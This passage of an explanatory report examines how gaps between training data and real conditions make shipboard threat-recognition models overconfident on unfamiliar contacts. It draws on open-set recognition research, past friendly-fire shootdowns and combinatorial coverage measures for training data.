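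Developers who recalibrate a classifier to a new class share also have to assume how the data have changed, because several different adjustments can make the average score match that share (Tasche, 2025, *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*). Liu found that the label-shift correction does not work after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial examples change what the rare class looks like.

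These remedies add no new information about the threat, so, like the importance weights described earlier, they cannot make up for conditions or weapons that nobody has recorded. SMOTE can interpolate between recorded speeds, but it has no basis for predicting a missile's echo in rain if no flight was recorded in rain. Giving a few flights a large weight may also make the model memorise their peculiarities.

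Generating extra training examples with a neural network does not necessarily help. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated micro-Doppler echoes from drones' propellers and birds' wings, then tried several ways of enlarging a training set of 300 examples per class. Accuracy was 84.6% without additions and fell to 78.0% with a generator that received only the class names. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute the drop to generated echoes whose rotor characteristics were wrong for their class. A generator constrained by rotor physics raised accuracy to 91.1%, but simply adding noise and small shifts to the original examples raised it to 91.0%.

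### Why a new object gets a familiar label

A classifier with a fixed list has to divide its confidence among the classes on that list. The usual design first calculates a raw score z for each class and then converts the raw scores into confidence scores with a formula called softmax:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^z over all classes)

Suppose a classifier gives a drone boat raw scores of 2 for fishing boat, −3 for drone, −4 for missile and −6 for airliner. Its confidence in "fishing boat" is 99%. If every raw score were 5 lower, the confidence would still be 99%, because only the differences between the scores matter. High confidence therefore means that "fishing boat" fits better than the other labels, but the label may still fit poorly.

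A model may give low scores to an object of a kind it wasn't trained on, but this isn't reliable. In an example from Nagy's guide, a model that knows only cats and dogs should score a coffee cup below the threshold for both. However, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common kind of neural network almost always becomes highly confident about inputs far enough from its training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw scores change linearly. Moving outwards in one direction eventually leads into a region with no further boundary in that direction, where the gap between the two highest scores normally keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

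Sensor readings have limited ranges, so a real object may never be very far from the training data. A new weapon that resembles something familiar is probably a more serious problem, and a network that recognises familiar types well can still be poor at rejecting unfamiliar ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on photographs of 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 other types. With an older image network, the system accepted as known 48% of the unknown aircraft that received a confidence of at least 0.9. With a stronger network, it correctly identified and accepted five times as many of the known aircraft, but it also accepted 87% of the unknown aircraft above that confidence level.

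### Open-set recognition

Classifiers like these rely on the closed-set assumption that every object belongs to a class on the list. Open-set recognition drops this assumption, so the model must both identify known classes correctly and detect when an object belongs to none of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this is considerably harder because the number of unknown classes is unlimited, so no training set can contain examples of them all.

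Researchers in military target recognition were slow to take up the idea. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, a project that involved the US Army's research laboratory, that existing target-recognition programs assumed a closed set, in which every target belongs to a class in the training data. They believed their work was the first to address the problem.

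Researchers test open-set methods by leaving some classes out of training and presenting them later as unknowns. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

The results vary widely by ship type and image collection. Awais and colleagues left out one type of ship at a time and scored each image by how far its network-extracted features were from those of the nearest known class. For tankers, the AUROC was 0.88 in one collection of satellite images and 0.48 in the other. The first collection was much sharper, but for fishing vessels it gave 0.66 and the coarser one 0.83, so sharpness does not explain the difference. The figures are also optimistic, because each comes from the best of six pretrained networks on that test.

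Low confidence did not reliably indicate an unknown ship. For tankers in the sharper collection, an unfamiliarity score based on the classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.43. The classifier therefore tended to be more confident about tankers, which were absent from its training data, than about the kinds of ship it was trained on.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's simulated drones gave similarly poor results. With two types of drone left out of training, the classifier that reached 91.1% accuracy on known classes had an AUROC of 0.557 for detecting the unknown ones. In a separate test with one type left out, accuracy on known classes was 93.9%, but the AUROC was 0.245, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

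The echoes of the two unknown drones, however, formed almost perfectly separate groups when compared with each other. A classifier trained without any examples from the physics-based generator separated them just as well. This grouping is of little use to a crew who cannot tell which echoes are unknown, but it could help analysts ashore sort unfamiliar recordings into possible new classes.

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, report much better results from the radio signals of real drones. In tests with 25 types of drone, their system was 95.1% accurate on known types and 96.1% in the open-set test. They trained a second network to imitate unknown signals, kept the imitations that fooled the classifier and used them to retrain its final layer. The method depends on drones transmitting video or control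 signals. A weapon on a preset route may transmit neither, so these results have limited relevance to a ship's radar.

Rejecting more contacts as unknown can catch more new weapons, but it also rejects more familiar objects. Chen and colleagues added a check on whether a photograph was close enough to training examples of the predicted aircraft. With the stronger network, the system then accepted 7% of confidently misidentified unknowns, down from 87%, but it also rejected 70% of the known aircraft, compared with 48% for a simple confidence threshold. A ship would have the base-rate problem again. If it met 2,000 familiar contacts in a day and the system wrongly called 5% of them unknown, the crew would get 100 false reports.

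An object labelled "unknown" may be something harmless, such as a new type of yacht, so the crew would have to judge it by its speed, heading and response to calls. Hand-written rules can use the same information, so they can still help when the model has no suitable label. A later section on updating models at sea returns to general methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, including known objects in strange conditions.

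### Drones and drone boats since 2022

The threats a navy has to recognise have changed quickly. In autumn 2022 Russia began striking Ukraine with large numbers of Iranian-designed one-way attack drones, which carry a warhead into their target. That October, Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with explosive drone boats. A year later the Houthis were launching drones at ships in the Red Sea.

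More navies now use drone boats. US forces first used them in combat in July 2026, sending three Corsairs against a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026). *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) places the attack at Bandar Abbas on 12 July. *UK-Made Drone Boat Was Used in Strike on Russian Supply Ship* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that a British company's boat has also taken part in Ukraine's campaign, which the article calls the world's fastest-moving setting for developing naval drone boats.

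These weapons are also taking on new roles. *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that in September one drone boat destroyed another for the first time, using a machine gun. *The first USV duel* (Cazalet, 2026) treats the fight as the beginning of drone-on-drone warfare at sea.

The same weapon can cause each of the problems in this section in turn. For example, developers might fix a model's list of classes in 2021 without including drone boats. The first drone boat to appear would then belong to an unseen class, and the model may classify it as a fishing boat with high confidence. After the attack, developers add a class for drone boats but have only a handful of recordings, so it is a sparse threat. Two years later they may have hundreds, and the main difficulty is then choosing a threshold that does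 not give the crew too many false alarms on a quiet patrol.

The drone boat class may also need revision. A drone boat with a machine gun does not have to ram its target, so a model that learned to recognise attackers from ramming runs may underrate the threat. The United States now operates drone boats too, so a correct "drone boat" label does not show which side the boat is on. A model trained only on hostile examples could rate a friendly boat as a threat.

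A broad class such as small attack craft can still fit a new design. Using many narrow classes can also reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier drone recogniser whose average accuracy fell from 99.7% with two classes to 46.8% with ten. But the crew learns less from a broad class about how fast the weapon is or how to stop it. One compromise is to train the model on broad classes and use a second model to suggest the exact type when the evidence is good enough.

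## How a recognition error becomes a wrong or missed engagement

A wrong label does no harm while it stays on a screen. Before it can lead to a wrong or missed engagement, it has to get past the crew and the ship's other sources of information. The argument that training-data mismatch endangers ships and bystanders therefore rests on four claims:

1. The ship meets contacts or conditions unlike the training data.
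2. The model makes more errors there, but its stated confidence does not fall to match.
3. The crew, or an automatic mode, act on the model's output.
4. Other checks, such as identification transponders, the flight path, a second sensor or a call to another unit, do not correct the error in time.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of harmless contacts are unfamiliar to the model, and the model confidently labels 2% of those as threats. The crew start to engage 10% of the mislabelled contacts, and the checks fail to stop 5% of those engagements. The result is three wrong engagements per 100,000 harmless contacts. If combat doubles all four figures, the rate rises sixteenfold. An attack could well raise them together, because it brings new weapons, tired operators and crowded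 radio circuits.

### Two invented engagements

A frigate has just arrived off a busy coast with a threat-recognition model trained mostly on recordings from the open ocean. Its crew have already fought off two drones that evening. A light aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield with a broken transponder, the device that answers identification queries. Clutter from the shore hides the aircraft until it is 20 km from the ship and flying towards it at 70 m/s. The training data contained many attack drones at that speed but hardly any light aircraft, so the model labels it "attack drone" with 0.96 confidence.

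If the aircraft is attacking, the crew want to intercept it 8 km from the frigate. It will reach that point in 171 seconds, and an interceptor needs about 11 seconds to get there, so they have about 160 seconds to decide. They query the transponder and get no answer. They call on the distress frequency, but the pilot is listening to the airfield's frequency. The infrared camera shows a small warm object. A nearby destroyer has identified the aircraft correctly, but its crew assume the frigate's crew know too. With 20 seconds left to decide, the tactical action officer orders a launch.

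Each of these checks gave a result about as likely for a light aircraft with a broken transponder as for a drone, so the officer's belief that the contact was a drone still rested mainly on the model's label. If the model had left the contact as "unknown", the officer might have seen the same results and waited for somebody to see it.

On another ship, a learned model removes clutter from the radar display. Its training examples of missiles all came from dry days. A missile at 300 m/s crosses the radar horizon 28 km away in heavy rain, and the model gives its weak echo a clutter score of 0.97 and hides it. By the earlier calculation, the crew must launch within 68 seconds to stop the missile 5 km from the ship. After 62 seconds, a radio receiver picks up the missile's homing signal, but the operators find no track on that bearing. They need 15 seconds to switch off the filter and find the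 echo, and another 5 to assign a weapon. The missile is then 3 km away, ten seconds from impact, and probably only the close-range gun can still stop it.

A false engagement happens only if somebody acts on an alarm, and the alarm at least gives people a reason to look at other evidence. An engagement can be missed without anyone acting, and in this example nothing on the display prompted the crew to check. A hand-written rule for fast, low, closing objects would have flagged the missile, but only if it received the track before the model discarded it. Letting a model add labels to tracks is therefore safer than letting it remove tracks.

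### Unfamiliar contacts and misplaced confidence

Plenty of evidence shows that ships meet the unexpected, from new kinds of drone to unfamiliar seas. Navies have also used conventional identification methods in places they did not suit. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the US Navy's tools for telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones were designed mainly for the open ocean. The Navy was using them in the Persian Gulf, which had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week.

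Training-data mismatch may matter little for missiles that the radar tracks well. An object flying 5 m above the waves at 300 m/s is not an airliner, and a model that receives its speed and height does not need to have trained on that exact missile to recognise the threat. Mismatch is a greater concern for drones, light aircraft and small boats, because their speeds overlap with those of harmless traffic and crews most need help with these contacts.

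The Yantai radar detectors and the aircraft-photograph classifiers described earlier were overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but no public test measures whether the same is true of a threat-recognition model aboard a warship. Each Yantai detector had learned from a single short recording, so a navy with years of data should do better. Designers can also add warnings for unfamiliar inputs, which a later section covers. But even a few errors that reach the crew with a high confidence score could lead to a wrong or missed engagement, and on present evidence it would be rash to assume that there will be none.

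### Whether people act on the label

Three shootdowns offer evidence about how people use a machine's output and how other checks fail, though there is no public evidence that a trained model caused any of them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists one of them, a Patriot air-defence shootdown in 2003, as *Incident 445*. However, its description mentions no trained model, and it wrongly names the Navy, not the Army, as Patriot's operator.

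A Patriot crew in Iraq fired at a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a report for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, the system identified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the operator approved without independently examining the other information available. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the operators had believed the missile was real and a direct threat. Its summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a plane for a much faster missile, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

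Even if crews rarely leave their systems in automatic mode, a person may not catch the model's mistakes. The Patriot operator did not catch that system's mistake. If an operator has only a few seconds and approves whatever the machine recommends, the result is much the same as in automatic mode. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

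Lewis also cites an experiment at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in which a guide robot led 40 people through an unfamiliar building. The robot went the wrong way, moved in circles or stopped. When the researchers then staged an emergency, everyone still followed it. Trained sailors might not do the same. Lewis reports the opposite problem, distrust, in Iraq and Afghanistan, where some forces kept using familiar equipment when better systems were available. A crew that distrusts a model may ignore a correct warning, which could cause a missed engagement.

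The USS Vincennes case is harder to attribute to excessive trust in a machine. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The official investigation compared recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew believed.

| | Aegis recordings at launch | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
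| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Civilian | Military, as used by Iranian F-14 fighters |

The investigation found that the system had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied on the system's data alone. In this case, the crew's reports were wrong.

The mistake began with a transponder reply. An operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared with the Iranian military, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield. About 90 seconds later, the airliner had left that area. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, and an atmospheric duct over the sea could have carried its signal to the ship. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner and reported it as an F-14.

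After that, several people remembered seeing or hearing that the aircraft was descending, although it climbed the whole time. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The captain's air-defence adviser could have read the true height on the console in front of him, but he trusted his colleagues' reports instead.

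*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, explains the descent differently, saying that the captain asked about the aircraft using an old track number, which the computer had since given to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The 1988 investigation ruled out a related confusion between data-link tracks and suggested that someone might have misread the display or mistaken range for altitude. On either account, the crew matched correct data to the wrong aircraft or misread the data, which a better classifier would not necessarily have prevented.

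Senior officers also disagreed about how much the F-14 label mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent towards the ship might have been decisive. If Crowe was right, removing a model's wrong label may not prevent a mistaken engagement when the crew already presume an unidentified contact is hostile. In that case, the default status of an unknown contact deserves as much attention as the model's accuracy.

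### How the other checks fail together

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missed the second jet by one or two plane lengths. The Houthis had attacked the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

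Unlike the crew of Vincennes, Gettysburg's crew were working with poor data. The identification system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know this. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how people aboard Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed, and how the returning jets were tagged "unknown". Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer coordinating the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both launches had come within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could not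 have saved either jet.

The investigators concluded that, even allowing for the faulty equipment, the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge it firmly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software problems, a senior officer told TWZ, and the fault in how the identification system worked with other equipment was not limited to cruisers.

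Faults like these make a set of checks much less reliable than one would expect from their separate failure rates. If a ship has three independent checks and each misses 5% of errors, all three will miss the same error once in 8,000 errors. If a shared fault, such as a damaged network or an overloaded crew, also disables all three checks 2% of the time, they will all miss about one error in 50. Adding a fourth check that depends on the same network would hardly help.

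Another ship may identify an aircraft correctly and still not correct the mistake. Near Vincennes, the captain of the frigate USS Sides judged that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed a steady climb, and he had detected none of the transmissions he would have expected from an F-14. Cox says the captain assumed Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment. Lewis found a similar pattern in past friendly-fire incidents, where somebody in the force usually knew the target was friendly but the information did not reach the people firing.

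Radio calls are also a weak test, because silence can have many causes. Vincennes broadcast seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air-traffic frequencies that the airliner's pilot was using. The warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were meant for. A missing transponder reply is similarly ambiguous. In March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado whose transponder had failed, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures, so even a correctly performed check can miss the error.

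Checks that work for almost every passing aircraft can still leave a crew wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 coalition sorties. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, those two incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which implies about 11 engagements in all.

Crews have limited time for all of these checks. The captain of Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The full interval was several times as long as a crew would have against most sea-skimming missiles.

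### People and rules can be unprepared too

Human operators and hand-written rules can suffer from a similar mismatch, so removing the model would not remove the underlying problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft in Iraq had "atrophied".

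The most serious objection to the argument is that a model that makes mistakes in unfamiliar conditions may still be worth having if the crew would make more mistakes without it. A fairly simple program could have compared the height that Vincennes' crew were reporting with the height in the ship's own computer, and warned them that the two disagreed. The useful test is to compare the same crew's errors with and without the model, in conditions unfamiliar to both the crew and the model, but none of the three cases provides that comparison.

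If a navy installs identical copies of a model on every ship, all of them will have the same blind spots. Copies that receive similar data will probably agree, so a second ship's label adds little evidence even though it looks like independent confirmation. Two human crews, by contrast, might disagree about a contact, as those of Vincennes and Sides did, and at least one of them could be right.

### Two analyses of the risk

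*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines training data for ship self-defence. In its scenario, a destroyer's AI has observed many swarms of drones, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the AI does not recognise it as a threat and makes no recommendation, and the drones attack.

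The team listed nine ways in which this scenario, or the opposite error of firing on harmless drones, could come about. They judged the likelihood and impact of each on five-point scales, then gave it an overall rating:

| Rating | Possible failures |
|---|---|
| High | Learning meaningless patterns; responding too late; recommending an ineffective response |
| Moderate | Faulty algorithms; outdated data on enemy tactics; outdated data on enemy forces; leaked training data; wrong balance between new and old data |
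| Low | Losing or overwriting training data |

Cruz and colleagues rated the scenario as high risk overall and said that this was the average of the individual ratings. But if low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.2, which is closer to moderate than to high. They acknowledge that they could not quantify the risks of hypothetical systems and relied on their own experience. The ratings are therefore best read as a list of priorities, and are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen.

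They also treat false engagements rather narrowly. They suggest that firing on harmless drones may not be a safety problem in itself, but could provoke an attack in return. That is reasonable for drones, since nobody is aboard, but it leaves out airliners and friendly jets, which were the aircraft hit in all the shootdowns described here.

To reduce the risks, the team recommend better algorithms, time limits for the AI's response, studies of how friendly forces behave, and updates on enemy tactics at least once a month. Monthly updates may be too slow in a war that changes as fast as the one in Ukraine. The team also recommend testing updates before installation. Testing takes time, so a navy would have to weigh the risk of using an outdated model against the risk of changing it hastily.

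Lewis's report for CNA is broader and pays more attention to the people using the AI. Lewis warns against trusting a system too much or too little, and argues that a crew should base its trust on experience of how well the system performs. Lewis recommends using live exercises, recorded operations and simulation to find out where a crew and its decision aid fail together. These experiments should cover varied missions, so that designers do not tune the aid to a single scenario, and researchers should measure the results in detail instead of asking observers whether the test went well.

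Lewis also suggests giving people more time to decide. American troops at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes fired on civilians they mistook for attackers. Placing checkpoints carefully gave the troops more time to react and helped them make better decisions. Ships have less freedom in where they operate, but their commanders can sometimes choose how close to get to a busy airport. Crowe similarly observed that Vincennes' powerful radar gave its crew much less of an advantage so near an airfield.

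### What a destroyer's officers might ask for

Babick writes as a destroyer's executive officer, the second-in-command, who is responsible for training across the ship. He wants onboard AI to be "bounded, transparent, and resilient". It should run on the ship's own computers with no outside connection, because an enemy may cut communications and a ship's transmissions can reveal its position. It should also show sailors the reasons for a recommendation and the level of confidence in it, since they may be reading its output after weeks of six hours on and six hours off.

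The first uses Babick proposes are spotting patterns in equipment faults, summarising logs, and finding emergency instructions quickly. These are sensible places to start because sailors usually have time to check a maintenance recommendation against the records behind it. In air defence, however, an explanation helps only if the officer has time to read it, and a confidence figure can mislead the officer if the model is overconfident in the conditions the ship has met.

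Babick also asks whether losing the AI in a major battle would expose a weakness that the crew had not trained for. A crew who had used it every day might be slower without it than a crew who had never had it. Exercises with the AI switched off would help prevent this. Exercises in which instructors secretly make it give confident wrong labels would show whether the crew still check their other sources of information and can do so before the time to fire runs out.

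## Measuring whether the data cover the expected conditions

Developers can look for gaps in a model's training data before an exercise or a battle by listing the conditions the ship is likely to meet and counting those missing from the data. The count depends heavily on which conditions they think to list, and a model can still fail in conditions that its data cover.

### Listing the conditions

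Measuring coverage starts with the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which a model should work. A requirement such as "must recognise drones at sea" is too vague to check, so developers break it into factors with a few possible values each. For example, sea state might be calm, moderate or rough, and the background might be open water or coast. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guide to testing during development, asks American testers to make sure that each requirement can be tested in practice. For civil ships, Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cover a model's operational context and data collection.

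Continuous factors such as wave height must be divided into ranges, and the choice of boundaries affects the result. If "moderate" means waves of 0.5 to 2.5 metres and every recording in that range comes from 0.6-metre waves, moderate seas will still count as covered. Narrower ranges would reveal the gap but create many more combinations to check.

Developers then remove combinations that cannot occur. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, offers free test-design software that can account for such constraints. Unlikely combinations should stay on the list, because otherwise a team can improve its score by declaring combinations missing from its data impossible.

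A radar echo or an infrared image has no built-in label for sea state. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, suggest taking factors such as sea state from metadata, the notes stored with each recording. The organisers of the Solent exercise kept such notes, but many public image collections lack them.

Developers have to base the list of expected conditions on the ship's mission, not on the training data. Lanus and Freeman describe estimating a model's operating envelope from the conditions in its training set, which shows what conditions the model could have learned from. But a dataset always covers all of an envelope derived from it, so developers need an independent list to find missing conditions.

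### Counting combinations

Checking each factor separately can miss important gaps. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) cites accidents that required a combination of conditions, such as a car's camera failing to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A dataset could include many white trucks and bright skies without showing the two together.

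Software testers have long dealt with this problem by checking combinations of a fixed size, t. With t = 2 they check pairs of values, and with t = 3 they check triples. Let C_t(D) be the set of t-way combinations that appear in a dataset D, and let U_t be the set of all the possible ones. The t-way coverage is

coverage = |C_t(D)| ÷ |U_t|

where the vertical bars mean the number of combinations in a set.

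Suppose a navy's expected conditions vary by four factors: sea state (calm, moderate, rough), background (open water, coast), target (missile, drone, boat) and geometry (head-on, crossing). Sea state and background form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of values, sea state and target form 9, and all the factors together form 37. The same method gives 60 triples. Suppose also that the training data contain every combination except those that involve a rough sea or a coast.

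| Size of combination | Possible | In the data | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| Pairs | 37 | 23 | 38% |
| Triples | 60 | 28 | 53% |
| All four factors | 36 | 12 | 67% |

Only two values are absent, but they leave two thirds of the complete situations uncovered. If the navy decides that boats cannot operate in rough seas, one pair and four triples are removed from the list. The share missing then falls to 36% for pairs and 50% for triples, although the data have not changed.

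A few well-chosen recordings can cover a surprising number of pairs. The nine in this table include all 37:

| | Missile | Drone | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | coast, crossing | open water, head-on | open water, head-on |
| Moderate | open water, head-on | open water, crossing | coast, head-on |
| Rough | open water, head-on | coast, head-on | open water, crossing |

These nine recordings also cover 34 triples, more than the 28 in the larger dataset from calm and moderate open water. But they don't include a missile flying head-on towards the ship with a coast behind it, which may be the most dangerous case on the list. A team that checked only pairs would miss this gap, because the recordings cover 100% of them.

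Checking every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten factors with four values each give 720 pairs, 7,680 triples and more than a million complete combinations. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) notes that software testers settle for small combinations because most software faults need just two, three or four conditions to appear. That finding comes from conventional programs and may not hold for a neural network that has learned from thousands of pixels.

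Including the target's class among the factors also helps find shortcuts that a model might learn. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives the example of a model that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its data lacked huskies in snow. If a navy's drone recordings all came from the coast and its missile recordings all came from open water, a table of pairs would show empty cells for drones in open water and missiles at the coast before anyone trained a model.

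### Comparing the data with a particular deployment

A ship seldom meets its whole envelope on one voyage. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore proposed comparing two datasets directly. Their measure, set-difference coverage, can give the share of combinations in use that the training data lack:

gap = |C_t(use) \ C_t(train)| ÷ |C_t(use)|

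The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Despite the measure's name, a higher value is worse. A gap of 0 means that the training data contain every combination the ship meets, and a gap of 1 means they contain none.

Suppose the navy in the example sends its ship to a coast where the sea is moderate or rough. The data lack 12 of the 23 pairs the ship will meet, a gap of 52%, and 22 of the 28 triples, a gap of 79%. If the ship patrols calm open water instead, both gaps are zero. The same training data may therefore suit one mission but not another.

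Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a similar decision about a model trained on desert data that may have to work in the Arctic. If the gap between the training data and Arctic conditions is small, commanders can use the model. Otherwise they might choose another model, collect the missing data, or have people monitor the model more closely in conditions the data don't cover. Their software, CODEX, is meant to help with such choices.

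### Coverage and error rates in experiments

A gap is a useful warning only if models tend to make more errors where combinations are missing. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues tested this with a model that detects aircraft in overhead images of California. The southern images lacked 12% of the pairs found in the north, and a model trained on them did worse in the north. The northern images lacked only 2% of the pairs found in the south, and a model trained on them did not do worse in the south.

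This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison between two regions. A measure unrelated to errors would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a larger test with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of the images. To make the map, they trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers. They then reduced those numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

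| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from the training data | Training pairs missing from the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Cody and colleagues base their case for a correlation on the last column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. That column measures how much of the training data is absent from the test. But a navy would want to know how much of the ship's surroundings is absent from the training data. The third column measures this, and it hardly changes after 15°. At 75° the training data contained 93% of the test pairs, yet the network was wrong four times out of five.

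The useful direction of measurement also differed between the two experiments. For the California model, the useful warning was the share of pairs in the new region that were missing from the training data. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the new region, would have predicted a drop for the model that transferred well. It would also raise an alarm for a ship that stayed in calm open water, because the ship never met the other conditions in its training data. The reverse measure may have worked for digits because the rotated images were concentrated in fewer regions of the map.

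The measure was better at identifying difficult images within a test set. Cody and colleagues counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs was missing from the training data. At 45°, the network's accuracy was 49% on the 8,317 covered images and 18% on the 1,683 uncovered ones. The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle. The measure could therefore help testers choose hard cases, but coverage does not guarantee good results, as accuracy on the covered images at 60° was only 31%.

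The digit itself is one of the four factors, so someone has to label an image before checking all of its pairs. A crew facing an unknown contact could check the sea state and background but not the contact's true class, so the check is better suited to planning and to analysis after an event.

Cody and colleagues also tried to build a better training set. They trained one network on 9,000 digits at 15° and another on 4,000 at each of 0°, 15° and 30°. On images at 30°, 45° and 60°, the first was about 73% accurate and the second about 85%. They credit the broader coverage, but the second network also had more data and had already trained at 30°. The three test angles were 0°, 15° and 30° from its nearest training angle, compared with 15°, 30° and 45° for the first network. In the earlier results, accuracy averaged about 90% over tests 0°, 15° and 30° from the training angle, so closer training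 angles alone could explain the gain.

Choosing new examples to fill gaps in coverage gives mixed results. Lanus, Lee and Freeman report that adding a few images from a new region improved a model more if they were chosen by set difference than if they were chosen at random. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses the same measure to choose which data to label next. But when Cody and colleagues adapted their digit network using only uncovered images, its accuracy did not improve, and mixing such images into a random sample made the sample less useful. Drawing images from the whole region around a gap worked better. A navy that finds a gap in its rough-sea data should therefore collect ordinary rough-sea recordings as well as the most unusual ones.

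### Finding out which factors matter

Developers can test whether a factor belongs on the list by leaving some of its values out of the training data. Lanus, Lee and Freeman did this with RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They repeatedly trained a model from scratch, each time excluding one condition but keeping the amount of data the same. They compared each trained model's results on test images with and without the excluded condition.

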